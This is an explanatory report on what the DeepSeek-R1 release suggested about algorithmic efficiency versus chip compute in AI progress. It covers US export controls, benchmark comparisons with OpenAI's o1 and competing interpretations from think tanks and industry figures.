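# What the DeepSeek-R1 Release Showed About Algorithms and Compute in AI Progress

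## What DeepSeek released and what it was taken to test

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the reasoning model that the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price. Anyone could download its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model.

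When DeepSeek released R1, the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek had trained on a chip that Nvidia, the leading maker, had weakened to comply. The company said the final training run of R1's base model cost $5.576 million, which was so low that many people doubted it. Because of these circumstances, commentators, investors and officials with opposed views of what drives AI progress all cited R1 as evidence.

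### Compute, training and better methods

Compute is the computing power used to develop, train or run a model. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run.

Most of that total usually goes into pretraining. The model processes a huge body of text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) to predict each next token better. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this rule to DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

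A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no reliable habit of checking its own work. DeepSeek added that habit by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company describes the loop. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition maths problem, and writes 16 separate attempts. A simple program rewards each attempt for a correct final answer and for the right format. The training procedure then compares each attempt with its siblings:

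advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the format reward is ignored, those 4 earn 1 each and the rest earn 0. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable, then repeats with new questions.

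DeepSeek ran this reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps on V3's base version, with no worked examples from people. The share of problems the model solved on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek started again from the base model to make R1. The company first trained on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained on some 800,000 selected samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

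This recipe needs compute both to train a good base model and to produce answers. Epoch AI points out that a weak base model seldom finds a correct answer, which leaves little to reward. A reasoning model also writes far more text per question, so each answer takes more compute. DeepSeek listed the ingredients as hard questions, a reliable checker and sufficient compute.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute required for a fixed level of pretraining performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the same performance takes about 2.8 times less compute after one year. Across the interval, the reduction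 ranges from roughly 1.8 to 5.3 times.

The same idea can express the value of a single technique. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define a technique's compute-equivalent gain as C′ ÷ C, where C is the training compute of a model with the technique and C′ is the estimated training compute the old method would need to match its performance. If a model with the technique matches one trained without it on five times the compute, the gain is 5.

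A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI method of training models on human examples and preferences, produced a more than 3,900-fold gain at following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports much smaller gains from new methods in small-scale experiments than the long-run trend suggests. The statement that a laboratory "became ten times more efficient" is therefore incomplete without the task and the scale.

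### From the chip rules to R1

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Epoch AI explains that if the links are slow, the chips spend too much time idle.

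Nvidia's H100, then its newest AI chip, fell under the rule. By March 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*, Nvidia was marketing the H800, an alternative that needed no licence. According to DeepSeek's engineers in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced the chip's capacity for very high-precision arithmetic. Training a language model makes little use of such precision, so the slower links were the main handicap. The policy analysts Heim and Huang judge that the H800 performed much like an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes.

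The Commerce Department closed this route on 17 October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials thought the modified chips could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. They therefore dropped the link-speed test that Nvidia had designed around and instead limited a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s freely for about seven months.

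Nvidia responded in November 2023 with the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says this chip has fewer processing cores but keeps fast memory, which suits it to running finished models. It is far weaker for training. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, rates the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, at almost six times the power of the H20. The H20 is therefore much more limited than the earlier export version, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1.

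OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It showed that a model trained to reason at length could do much better on hard problems. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, so outside researchers had to guess how the method worked.

DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's o1-preview within about two months. Verdict, a technology news site, dates the preview of R1 to November 2024. DeepSeek offered it free on the web, with a limit of 50 messages a day, and let users see the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed*, a news item on the launch, reported that it performed close to the level of o1-preview on several tests of mathematics and problem solving.

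V3 followed in December. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the cost figure that became famous a month later, and states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also discloses that it had used a model of the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning, so work on R1 was well advanced before V3 came out. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces V3's main architectural idea, which splits a model into many parts and uses only a few at a time, through Google's work of 2020 and several papers from 2024, including one by DeepSeek.

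R1 followed on the day of President Trump's inauguration. DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1" and published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The company expressly allowed others to train models on R1's outputs, a practice known as distillation, and released six smaller models it had made this way.

The alarm came a week later, when Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January and commentators compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. By then the preview had been public for two months and the cost figure for one, so the technical information available to people who followed the field changed little in the last week of January.

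### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 measures, and o1 was ahead on 6. The figures below, from *DeepSeek-R1*, are all percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Measure | What it tests | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General academic knowledge | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 47.0 | 30.1 |
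| Codeforces, percentile | Programming contests | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Codeforces, rating | Programming contests | 2061 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| DROP | Reasoning over passages of text | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2 | 79.8 |
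| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.4 | 97.3 |

The six-to-five count looks more exact than it is because it includes Codeforces twice, in different units. On distinct tests, each model leads on five. The margins are more informative. R1 never leads by more than 2.5 points, while o1 leads by 8.4 on Aider-Polyglot and by 16.9 on SimpleQA. R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer, the focus of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, but trailed clearly on factual recall.

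DeepSeek also used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because access to the model from mainland China was difficult, so the two models may have been tested under different conditions. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because laboratories tend to publish results that make their own models look good, but thought the difference was small. User votes also suggested that the models were close. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

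R1 had caught up with the best reasoning model available to the public, but it was not at the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at the time. OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, though the public could not yet use it.

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. That ratio is a poor guide to the relative cost of running the two models. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's large profit margin and DeepSeek's very thin one, though it did not rule out that R1 was also somewhat cheaper to run.

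### Three readings of the release

The efficiency reading is that R1 showed better methods can largely replace chips. Yasir Atalan of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 called into question the usual assumption that American companies led partly because they could afford enormous amounts of compute. He did not fully adopt the efficiency reading, and expected chip limits to hamper China in serving large numbers of users. If the reading is right, a skilled team with a few thousand second-rate chips can build something close to the best AI in the world. Many more companies and countries could then do it, and chip controls would slow them little. The controls might even push engineers to develop the efficient methods that make the controls ineffective.

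On the compute reading, R1 was part of a normal decline in training costs, and access to chips still determines who leads. Heim and Huang argued that training a model of a given ability has always become cheaper over time, and that a company with a far larger cluster can use the same savings to build a stronger model. Many developers will then be able to build models that would have been impressive a year or two earlier, but whoever has the most compute will have the most capable ones. On this view, export controls do slow China, but with a delay, because its data centres were still running on chips bought before the rules tightened.

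The imitation reading emphasizes that DeepSeek repeated what OpenAI had shown to be possible four months earlier. *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published in the newsletter Interconnects the day after the release, took R1 to confirm that new technical recipes rarely protect a leader for long, because a proof of concept or a leak normally spreads the knowledge. On this reading, being first may still take great resources, but any competent group can follow within months. Chip controls would then matter only to the extent that copying needs chips, and a government that wants to preserve a lead would have to worry at least as much about secrecy as about chips.

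These readings are partly compatible. Someone could believe both that access to chips determines who takes the lead and that imitation determines how long it lasts. But the efficiency and compute readings conflict over whether rivals can use better methods to close a lead created by a tenfold advantage in chips.

### Why a striking event can be weak evidence

An indicator is an observable event or measurement that helps to judge which scenario is unfolding. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one scenario than under another.

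Suppose a colleague's desk is empty, and you think it equally likely that they are on holiday or ill. The empty desk doesn't help you decide, because you would see it either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1. You then email them and get an automatic reply. If 80% of people who go on holiday set one up, but only 10% of people who wake up ill do, the reply's likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. Multiplying your starting odds by 8 turns even odds into 8 to 1 in favour of a holiday, a probability of about 89%.

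A Chinese company matched o1 within months, at a low price. Someone who believed in the efficiency reading would have expected such a model, but so would someone who believed that costs fall steeply every year or that known results spread fast. That fact alone could surprise the public and still do little to separate the three explanations, because the likelihood ratio depends on how probable the event was under each explanation, not on how improbable people thought it was.

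The readings differ more in their predictions, for instance about DeepSeek's capability lag, the number of months by which its best model trails the frontier. If methods can replace chips, the lag should stay small or shrink even while American companies buy many times more compute. If chips matter most, the lag should widen as those purchases lead to stronger models. If DeepSeek mostly imitates other labs, the lag should settle near the time that copying takes, and DeepSeek should seldom reach a new capability first.

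## The view that better methods can replace chips

The view that better methods can replace chips has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that export controls cannot prevent a Chinese company from building a model close to the frontier. The strong form is that compute no longer limits the frontier at all, so a developer with few chips can match one with many. In *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen (2025) noted that many commentators claimed both that the controls had failed and that leading AI did not need huge numbers of advanced chips. He saw some merit in the first claim and rejected the second.

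### Brookings, CSIS and the "Sputnik moment"

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the Washington think tank Brookings published the commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). It argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese AI, provided that DeepSeek's cost figures proved accurate. It reasoned that engineers who cannot get more chips have to look for better methods, while a company that can always get more has little reason to use them sparingly. The commentary still treated compute as important, since it warned that China would one day make leading chips of its own and would then have both ample compute and efficient algorithms.

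Yasir Atalan's piece for CSIS cited, besides DeepSeek, three other Chinese labs that had announced models around the same time and said these could match or beat o1 on key tests. Atalan concluded that export controls "cannot kill innovation" and recommended narrower, better-enforced rules. But Atalan argued that R1 was not a Sputnik moment, because Chinese models still depended on American hardware. Atalan also expected demand for powerful chips to keep growing. Both think-tank pieces therefore support only the weak form.

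The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the Sputnik comparison famous when he posted "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January 2025, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. The post did not mention chips or export controls. In another post, Andreessen praised R1 as a breakthrough and, because it was open source, "a profound gift to the world". Hetzner, rather than Andreessen, inferred that AI models might not need tens of thousands of the newest chips and that Nvidia therefore stood to lose.

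Sputnik is also an odd precedent for doing more with less, since the United States responded to it with an expensive crash programme. Alex Rampell, of Andreessen's own firm, recalled that programme and called the analogy imprecise. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) stressed open source instead and predicted that cheaper AI would be used far more.

The strong form had other advocates. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) argued that DeepSeek had shown that "algorithmic innovations can overcome scaling laws", the regular patterns in how models improve as developers add compute and data. It predicted that owners of chip stockpiles would no longer dominate AI and that creative engineering would win. Tobias Feakin, in *DeepSeek’s Disruption*, a commentary for the London security think tank RUSI, wrote that DeepSeek "decouples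 AI from the concept of chip supremacy".

Feakin's position is less settled than that phrase makes it sound. He went on to say that leading AI no longer depends *exclusively* on massive compute and advanced chips, a claim almost anyone could accept. He also suggested that the United States might have to extend its controls to weaker chips, which would have little point if chips no longer mattered.

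Chinese specialists were more cautious than The Diplomat. Dozens of AI researchers, investors and industry insiders discussed DeepSeek at a closed meeting on 26 January. According to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek the view from China*, one of the meeting's core conclusions was that demand for compute remained strong.

### From scarce chips to equal models

The full argument is that a shortage of chips forces engineers to find more efficient methods, that others can copy those methods, and that the number of chips a developer owns then stops predicting how good its models are.

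There is fair evidence that scarcity shaped DeepSeek's work. Allen, following the analyst Ben Thompson, pointed out that many of its improvements suit chips with slow links, the main handicap of the H800. From the New World's *DeepSeek V3 and R1* describes one of them: DeepSeek scheduled the training so that chips exchanged data while they calculated, instead of pausing to do so. A company with full-speed H100s would have gained less from this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* presents in English, that the company studied new model structures to get stronger models out of limited resources.

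But scarcity cannot be the whole cause. American firms had plenty of chips, and Allen added that they already understood some of the same methods and had not disclosed them. Multi-head latent attention, one of DeepSeek's main efficiency improvements, started as a young researcher's idea for an alternative to the standard design, and a team then spent months making it work. Liang thought Chinese companies lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, both of which a company could have without a chip shortage.

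*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This is weaker support than it seems for the view that better methods can replace chips, because the companies did not train language models. Also, a firm that loses a supplier may spend more on research just to develop its own version of what it used to buy.

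The spread of efficient methods is easier to confirm. Atalan expected start-ups to reproduce DeepSeek's methods at low cost. Huxiu's later article *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) reports that multi-head latent attention spread through the whole Chinese industry within a year. With this technique, a model needs 93% less memory to keep track of the text it has already processed. The Chinese-language article is about a group of American AI specialists who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations.

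DeepSeek's savings alone do not show that better methods can replace chips because, as Heim and Huang argued, companies with larger clusters can use the same savings. From the New World adds that a few of V3's tricks are specific to the H800, but that American firms could adopt most of the others. The strong form of the view therefore also has to assume that extra compute soon adds too little to matter.

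Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue for that premise in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, where "meek models" are those with a limited compute budget. They consider how well a model predicts the next token in a fixed kind of text, where each further increase in compute brings a smaller improvement. In an invented example, every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of a model's avoidable error. If a small developer's model has an avoidable error of 1.00, a rival's model with ten times the compute has 0.80, a gap of 0.20. After both developers multiply their compute by a thousand, the errors are about 0.51 and 0.41. The gap has halved to about 0.10, although the rival still has ten times the compute.

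Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that even a company that scales exponentially faster than the others will eventually have little advantage. In the invented example, the leader can't lead by more than the follower's avoidable error, which keeps falling as long as the follower keeps adding compute. But the gap can widen for a long time before it closes. The theory is therefore compatible with a growing American lead in 2025 and 2026, and gives a government little reason to disregard chips over the next few years.

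How close two models appear also depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends this framework, points out that scores with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, must eventually converge. Two models can both approach 100% on a test while one remains far better at harder work. R1 and o1 both scored so near the maximum on MATH-500 that the test could show little difference between them.

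In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) rate AI systems on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, and derive a size beyond which a larger model rates worse overall. This sounds like the strong form of the view, but it concerns the overall rating rather than capability, which keeps rising with size in their formula. A hospital might sensibly choose a smaller model for its better overall rating, even though a larger one would be more capable.

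### What each form predicted

The table puts the two forms into predictions that events in 2025 and 2026 could contradict.

| Form | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The best Chinese models stay within a year of the frontier despite the controls | A lag of more than a year |
| Weak | Other Chinese labs besides DeepSeek develop methods that save compute | DeepSeek remains an isolated case |
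| Strong | The Chinese lag shrinks even while American companies' advantage in compute grows | A steady or widening lag |
| Strong | Small companies and middle powers train models at the frontier | Only the largest users of compute do so |
| Strong | Leading developers cut their spending on training chips and keep their position | Spending rises, and the biggest spenders lead |

The one-year limit is arbitrary, but without some number, "near the frontier" could fit any outcome. Brookings was confident that other Chinese labs were developing efficient methods, and The Diplomat expected small players and middle powers to join the competition. President Trump made the most direct prediction of lower spending on the day of the market fall. He told Republican members of Congress that companies would spend less and "get the same result, hopefully", according to remarks reproduced in ChinaTalk's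 *DeepSeek*.

The spending prediction has to be about training, because Atalan, Rampell and Feakin all expected efficiency to increase the use of AI or of the resources behind it. A rise in total chip sales would therefore not contradict them. Brookings gave no date for its forecast that China would "inevitably" make leading chips, so two years of evidence cannot refute it. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reported that experts thought tighter American restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term while adding to Beijing's incentive to develop its own.

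Huxiu's article of May 2026 put Chinese models 6 to 8 months behind American ones. Six months later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible lag of up to nine months. These figures fit the weak form. They don't suggest that the lag is shrinking, as the strong form requires, though the two articles may measure it differently. A lag of several months would also fit the imitation reading, so it does little to show that scarcity or efficient methods were responsible.

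### Can a shortage cost more than it yields?

The most direct objection to the argument from scarcity is that a shortage can make engineers more efficient and still leave them worse off. As a rough approximation, what a lab can achieve depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency with which it uses that compute. Suppose export controls leave a lab with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have bought, and the pressure leads it to methods that double its efficiency:

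¼ × 2 = ½

The lab now has an impressive record of innovation, but only half the effective compute it would have had without the controls. For the lab to break even, the shortage would have had to quadruple its efficiency, counting only savings the lab would otherwise have missed. The shortage may even slow the search for savings, because researchers need compute to test new methods, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

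Huxiu's article estimates that China can deploy one-eighth as much AI compute as the United States, and that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from each unit as standard scaling laws predict. If American labs perform as those laws predict, China's effective total is between 0.5 and 0.9 of the American one. This calculation is rough because not all of a country's compute goes to training, and part of the Chinese labs' surplus may come from copying American results. Still, the figures leave China short of parity, even though they come from an article that celebrates Chinese efficiency.

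In the July 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. Weaker model structures and training doubled the compute they needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again. The controls had been in force for almost two years by then. If scarcity reliably made labs more efficient, Chinese labs should have been ahead on this measure, but Liang thought they were well behind.

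Kevin Xu, a technology investor, told ChinaTalk after R1's release that Chinese labs would have gone much further without the controls. According to a leak Xu relayed, Liang told China's premier, Li Qiang, at a January 2025 meeting that DeepSeek needed more chips.

A defender of the efficiency reading can reply that the problem Liang described made DeepSeek's work harder but did not prevent it. DeepSeek released R1 six months after the interview, with the chips it had. Most companies would like more of their scarcest input, but that does not prove they cannot succeed with less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes Liang's remark and still concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing near-frontier models. Its main evidence is V3, which took about an eleventh as many chip-hours to train as Llama 3.1, a comparable model from Meta.

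This reply works for the weak form, which allows for controls that slow a company down, but much less well for the strong form. If methods could fully replace chips, a company with enough money and very good engineers could have put both into research and treated the ban as a nuisance. A chip shortage that at first only slows a lab can also stop it from keeping up as the shortage grows. The lab may find the twofold saving in compute it needs one year, then fail to find the tenfold saving it needs two years later.

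## The view that R1 was on trend and chips still decide

The best-known case for the compute reading came from Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, the American competitor of DeepSeek that makes the Claude models. On 29 January 2025, a few weeks after arguing for stronger export controls, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's models were about what people should have expected given the falling cost of AI. He thought the controls now mattered even more.

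Anthropic would benefit from the export controls Amodei recommends. They hold back a competitor and leave more chips for American buyers, because Nvidia could not make enough for everyone, as Gregory Allen explained in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Some of Amodei's evidence also comes from Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders cannot check. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for versions of it from people who don't sell AI. Lennart Heim, who led compute research at the think tank RAND, offers one. He also favours the controls, but he published the core of his argument in 2023, more than a year before R1.

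### Amodei's three dynamics

Amodei starts with scaling, which means that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, one that costs $10 million solves 40%, and one that costs $100 million solves 60%.

Better methods and better chips shift this curve. Amodei calls the size of a shift a compute multiplier, which for a new method is the same thing as its compute-equivalent gain. He says AI companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. His figures fit a simple formula:

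score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(multiplier × spending in millions of dollars)

With a multiplier of 2, a company that spends $10 million moves from 40% to 46%, and one that spends $100 million moves from 60% to 66%, so the gap is still 20 points. To close it, the smaller company would need a tenfold multiplier that the larger one lacked, but DeepSeek had published its methods, so the larger company could use them too.

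This conclusion depends on whether further increases in spending keep bringing equal gains. In Amodei's example, every tenfold increase adds the same 20 points, which he suggests might in practice be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's. Gundlach and colleagues expect each increase to add less than the one before, which eventually shrinks the leader's advantage.

The company with $100 million could instead have kept the saving by spending $50 million and staying at 60%. Amodei expects companies to spend the full amount on a better model, and then to raise the budget, because more capable systems are so valuable to them. He thinks people who predict lower spending imagine AI as a product of fixed quality that gets cheaper. Spending before R1 supports his view. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites estimates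 that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million on GPT-4, even though methods and chips had both improved in between.

Amodei's third dynamic is that developers sometimes find a new kind of training to scale up. In 2024 they began scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning. Every lab was still spending so little on it, Amodei wrote, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. A lab with few chips can afford $1 million about as easily as its richest rival, so several companies with a strong base model could make good reasoning models at the same time. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He was therefore more impressed by V3 than by R1, which he thought had probably cost very little to make once V3 existed.

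Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, took a similar view in an interview with ChinaTalk. He compared the new reasoning models to GPT-2, OpenAI's unreliable 2019 language model. He doubted that DeepSeek could get from o1's level to o3's as fast as OpenAI had, because OpenAI had many more chips.

If Amodei and Brundage were right, R1 matched o1 at the one stage of the new method when a large advantage in chips made little difference. But in January 2025 nobody could be sure that more spending on reinforcement learning would keep improving models. If the gains had run out at, say, $10 million, that advantage would have continued to make little difference.

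The compute reading also combines two claims, that DeepSeek's cost saving was normal and that chips decide who leads, and it is possible to accept one without the other. Amodei estimated that even an eightfold saving on American models from a year earlier would have been on trend. A Chinese engineer accepted the first claim but rejected the second in a reply to Amodei published in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer thought that any team with enough capital and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025, and that export controls might delay some breakthroughs but could not settle the outcome. Amodei's case for a lasting American lead has to assume that falling costs help the developers with the most chips at least as much as they help everyone else.

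### Heim's two effects of efficiency

This premise comes from Heim's work with Pilz and Brown. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and f is how well chips and algorithms turn that money into performance. When f improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) introduced both terms for improvements that let a model learn from less data.

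Pilz and colleagues describe how a new capability spreads across three kinds of developer. The biggest spender reaches it first. After further improvements, a company with a moderate budget can train a model that has it, and later an individual can too. But by the time the second company catches up, the biggest spender has used the same improvements to go further. An observer who watches only the old capability sees a gap close. Heim and his co-authors would say that this observer sees the access effect but misses the performance effect.

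The model starts with the simplifying assumptions that every developer benefits equally from each improvement, spends the same amount every year and uses only models it has trained itself. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens their lead. But anyone can use a model with published weights, such as R1, without paying to train it, and so can a spy who steals weights.

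Pilz and colleagues say that followers catch up with the leaders when performance on a task has a ceiling, and that something similar happens if the returns to compute fall quickly enough. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times more compute can hardly do better. Pilz and colleagues therefore disagree with Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems. Both groups accept that diminishing returns can erode a lead, but it is still unclear how soon that will happen for the abilities people care about.

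### Why controls would take years to work

DeepSeek matched o1 despite the export controls, which is an objection to the view that chips decide who leads. Amodei replies partly that DeepSeek was not very short of chips. If it had the 50,000 reported at the time, its chip supply was within a factor of two or three of those of the major American companies. In his view, R1 is therefore poor evidence about labs with few chips, since DeepSeek was not yet one of them. Brundage, however, thought the shortage was real enough to have forced DeepSeek to be efficient.

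Heim answers that controls restrict the supply of chips over the long term and seldom stop a particular training run. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation from before R1's release, he estimated that the systems of the day used around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could still obtain. He thought later systems might need millions. For example, a company that owns 30,000 chips and cannot buy more could train a model that needs 20,000, but it could not train one that needs 200,000 in the same amount of time. The controls start to matter when frontier models need more chips than the company has, which may be years after the government imposes them.

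Chinese companies had several ways to build stockpiles. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, before the first controls. American officials expected Nvidia to need years to design chips that complied with the rules. But Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses built into the chips, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not fix it until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

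The same thing happened with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Ashley Lin and Heim note in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that reports of a planned American ban came out in July 2024 but the ban did not follow until December, which gave Chinese buyers months to stock up. The largest leak was in Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC unknowingly produced about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for the Chinese company Huawei, which had ordered them through another firm. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as about 1 million H100s.

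That figure is a problem for Amodei's argument that China could hide purchases of tens of thousands of chips but would find it hard to smuggle a million. Huawei got the equivalent of a million without smuggling finished Nvidia chips. Controls may work slowly, but that does not show that leaks of this size will stop.

The time between chip generations further delays the effect of export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) says a new generation takes two to three years to develop and deliver. In 2023, the American rules set a fixed limit on performance at roughly the level of the H100. This affected new purchases at once, because the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance, according to RAND. But the H800s that Chinese companies already owned were still close to the best chips in wide use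 when R1 came out, since Nvidia had only just begun to deliver the generation after the H100. The gap grows as Nvidia releases faster chips that Chinese companies aren't allowed to buy and as their old ones wear out.

### What the compute reading predicted

Amodei predicted in the essay that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would end "rapidly". He expected the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the big American companies to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, the groups of linked chips on which companies train models. He also predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Heim forecast that China would probably match American models during 2025, which might seem to support the other side. In 2026 the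 Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, restated the view that chips still decide and gave a figure for the difference in chip quality.

| Prediction | Source | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs can match each other on reasoning only for a short time | Amodei | Soon after January 2025 | Labs with far less compute keep up after reinforcement learning becomes expensive |
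| DeepSeek falls much further behind in chips | Amodei | Next generation of clusters | The gap stays about the same |
| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things needs millions of chips | Amodei | Most likely 2026–2027 | A developer builds it with far fewer |
| Chinese models match American ones for a time | RAND | 2025 | A clear American lead all year |
| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's best chip grows from 5–8 times to 17 times | Hudson Institute | 2027 | The advantage stays the same or shrinks |

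Most of these predictions are weak tests of whether the compute reading or the efficiency reading is right. Someone who believes that methods can replace chips may agree that America will have more and better chips and still expect Chinese models to keep up. The arrival date of very powerful AI is also a weak test because it depends on the pace of the whole field. The prediction about reasoning models is the most useful because it links chips to results, but it gives no date, only the word "rapidly".

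### Can "delay" explain everything?

A supporter of the compute reading can take a large Chinese lag as evidence that export controls are working, and a small lag as evidence that they have not had time to work. If the view fits both outcomes equally well, neither outcome is evidence for it.

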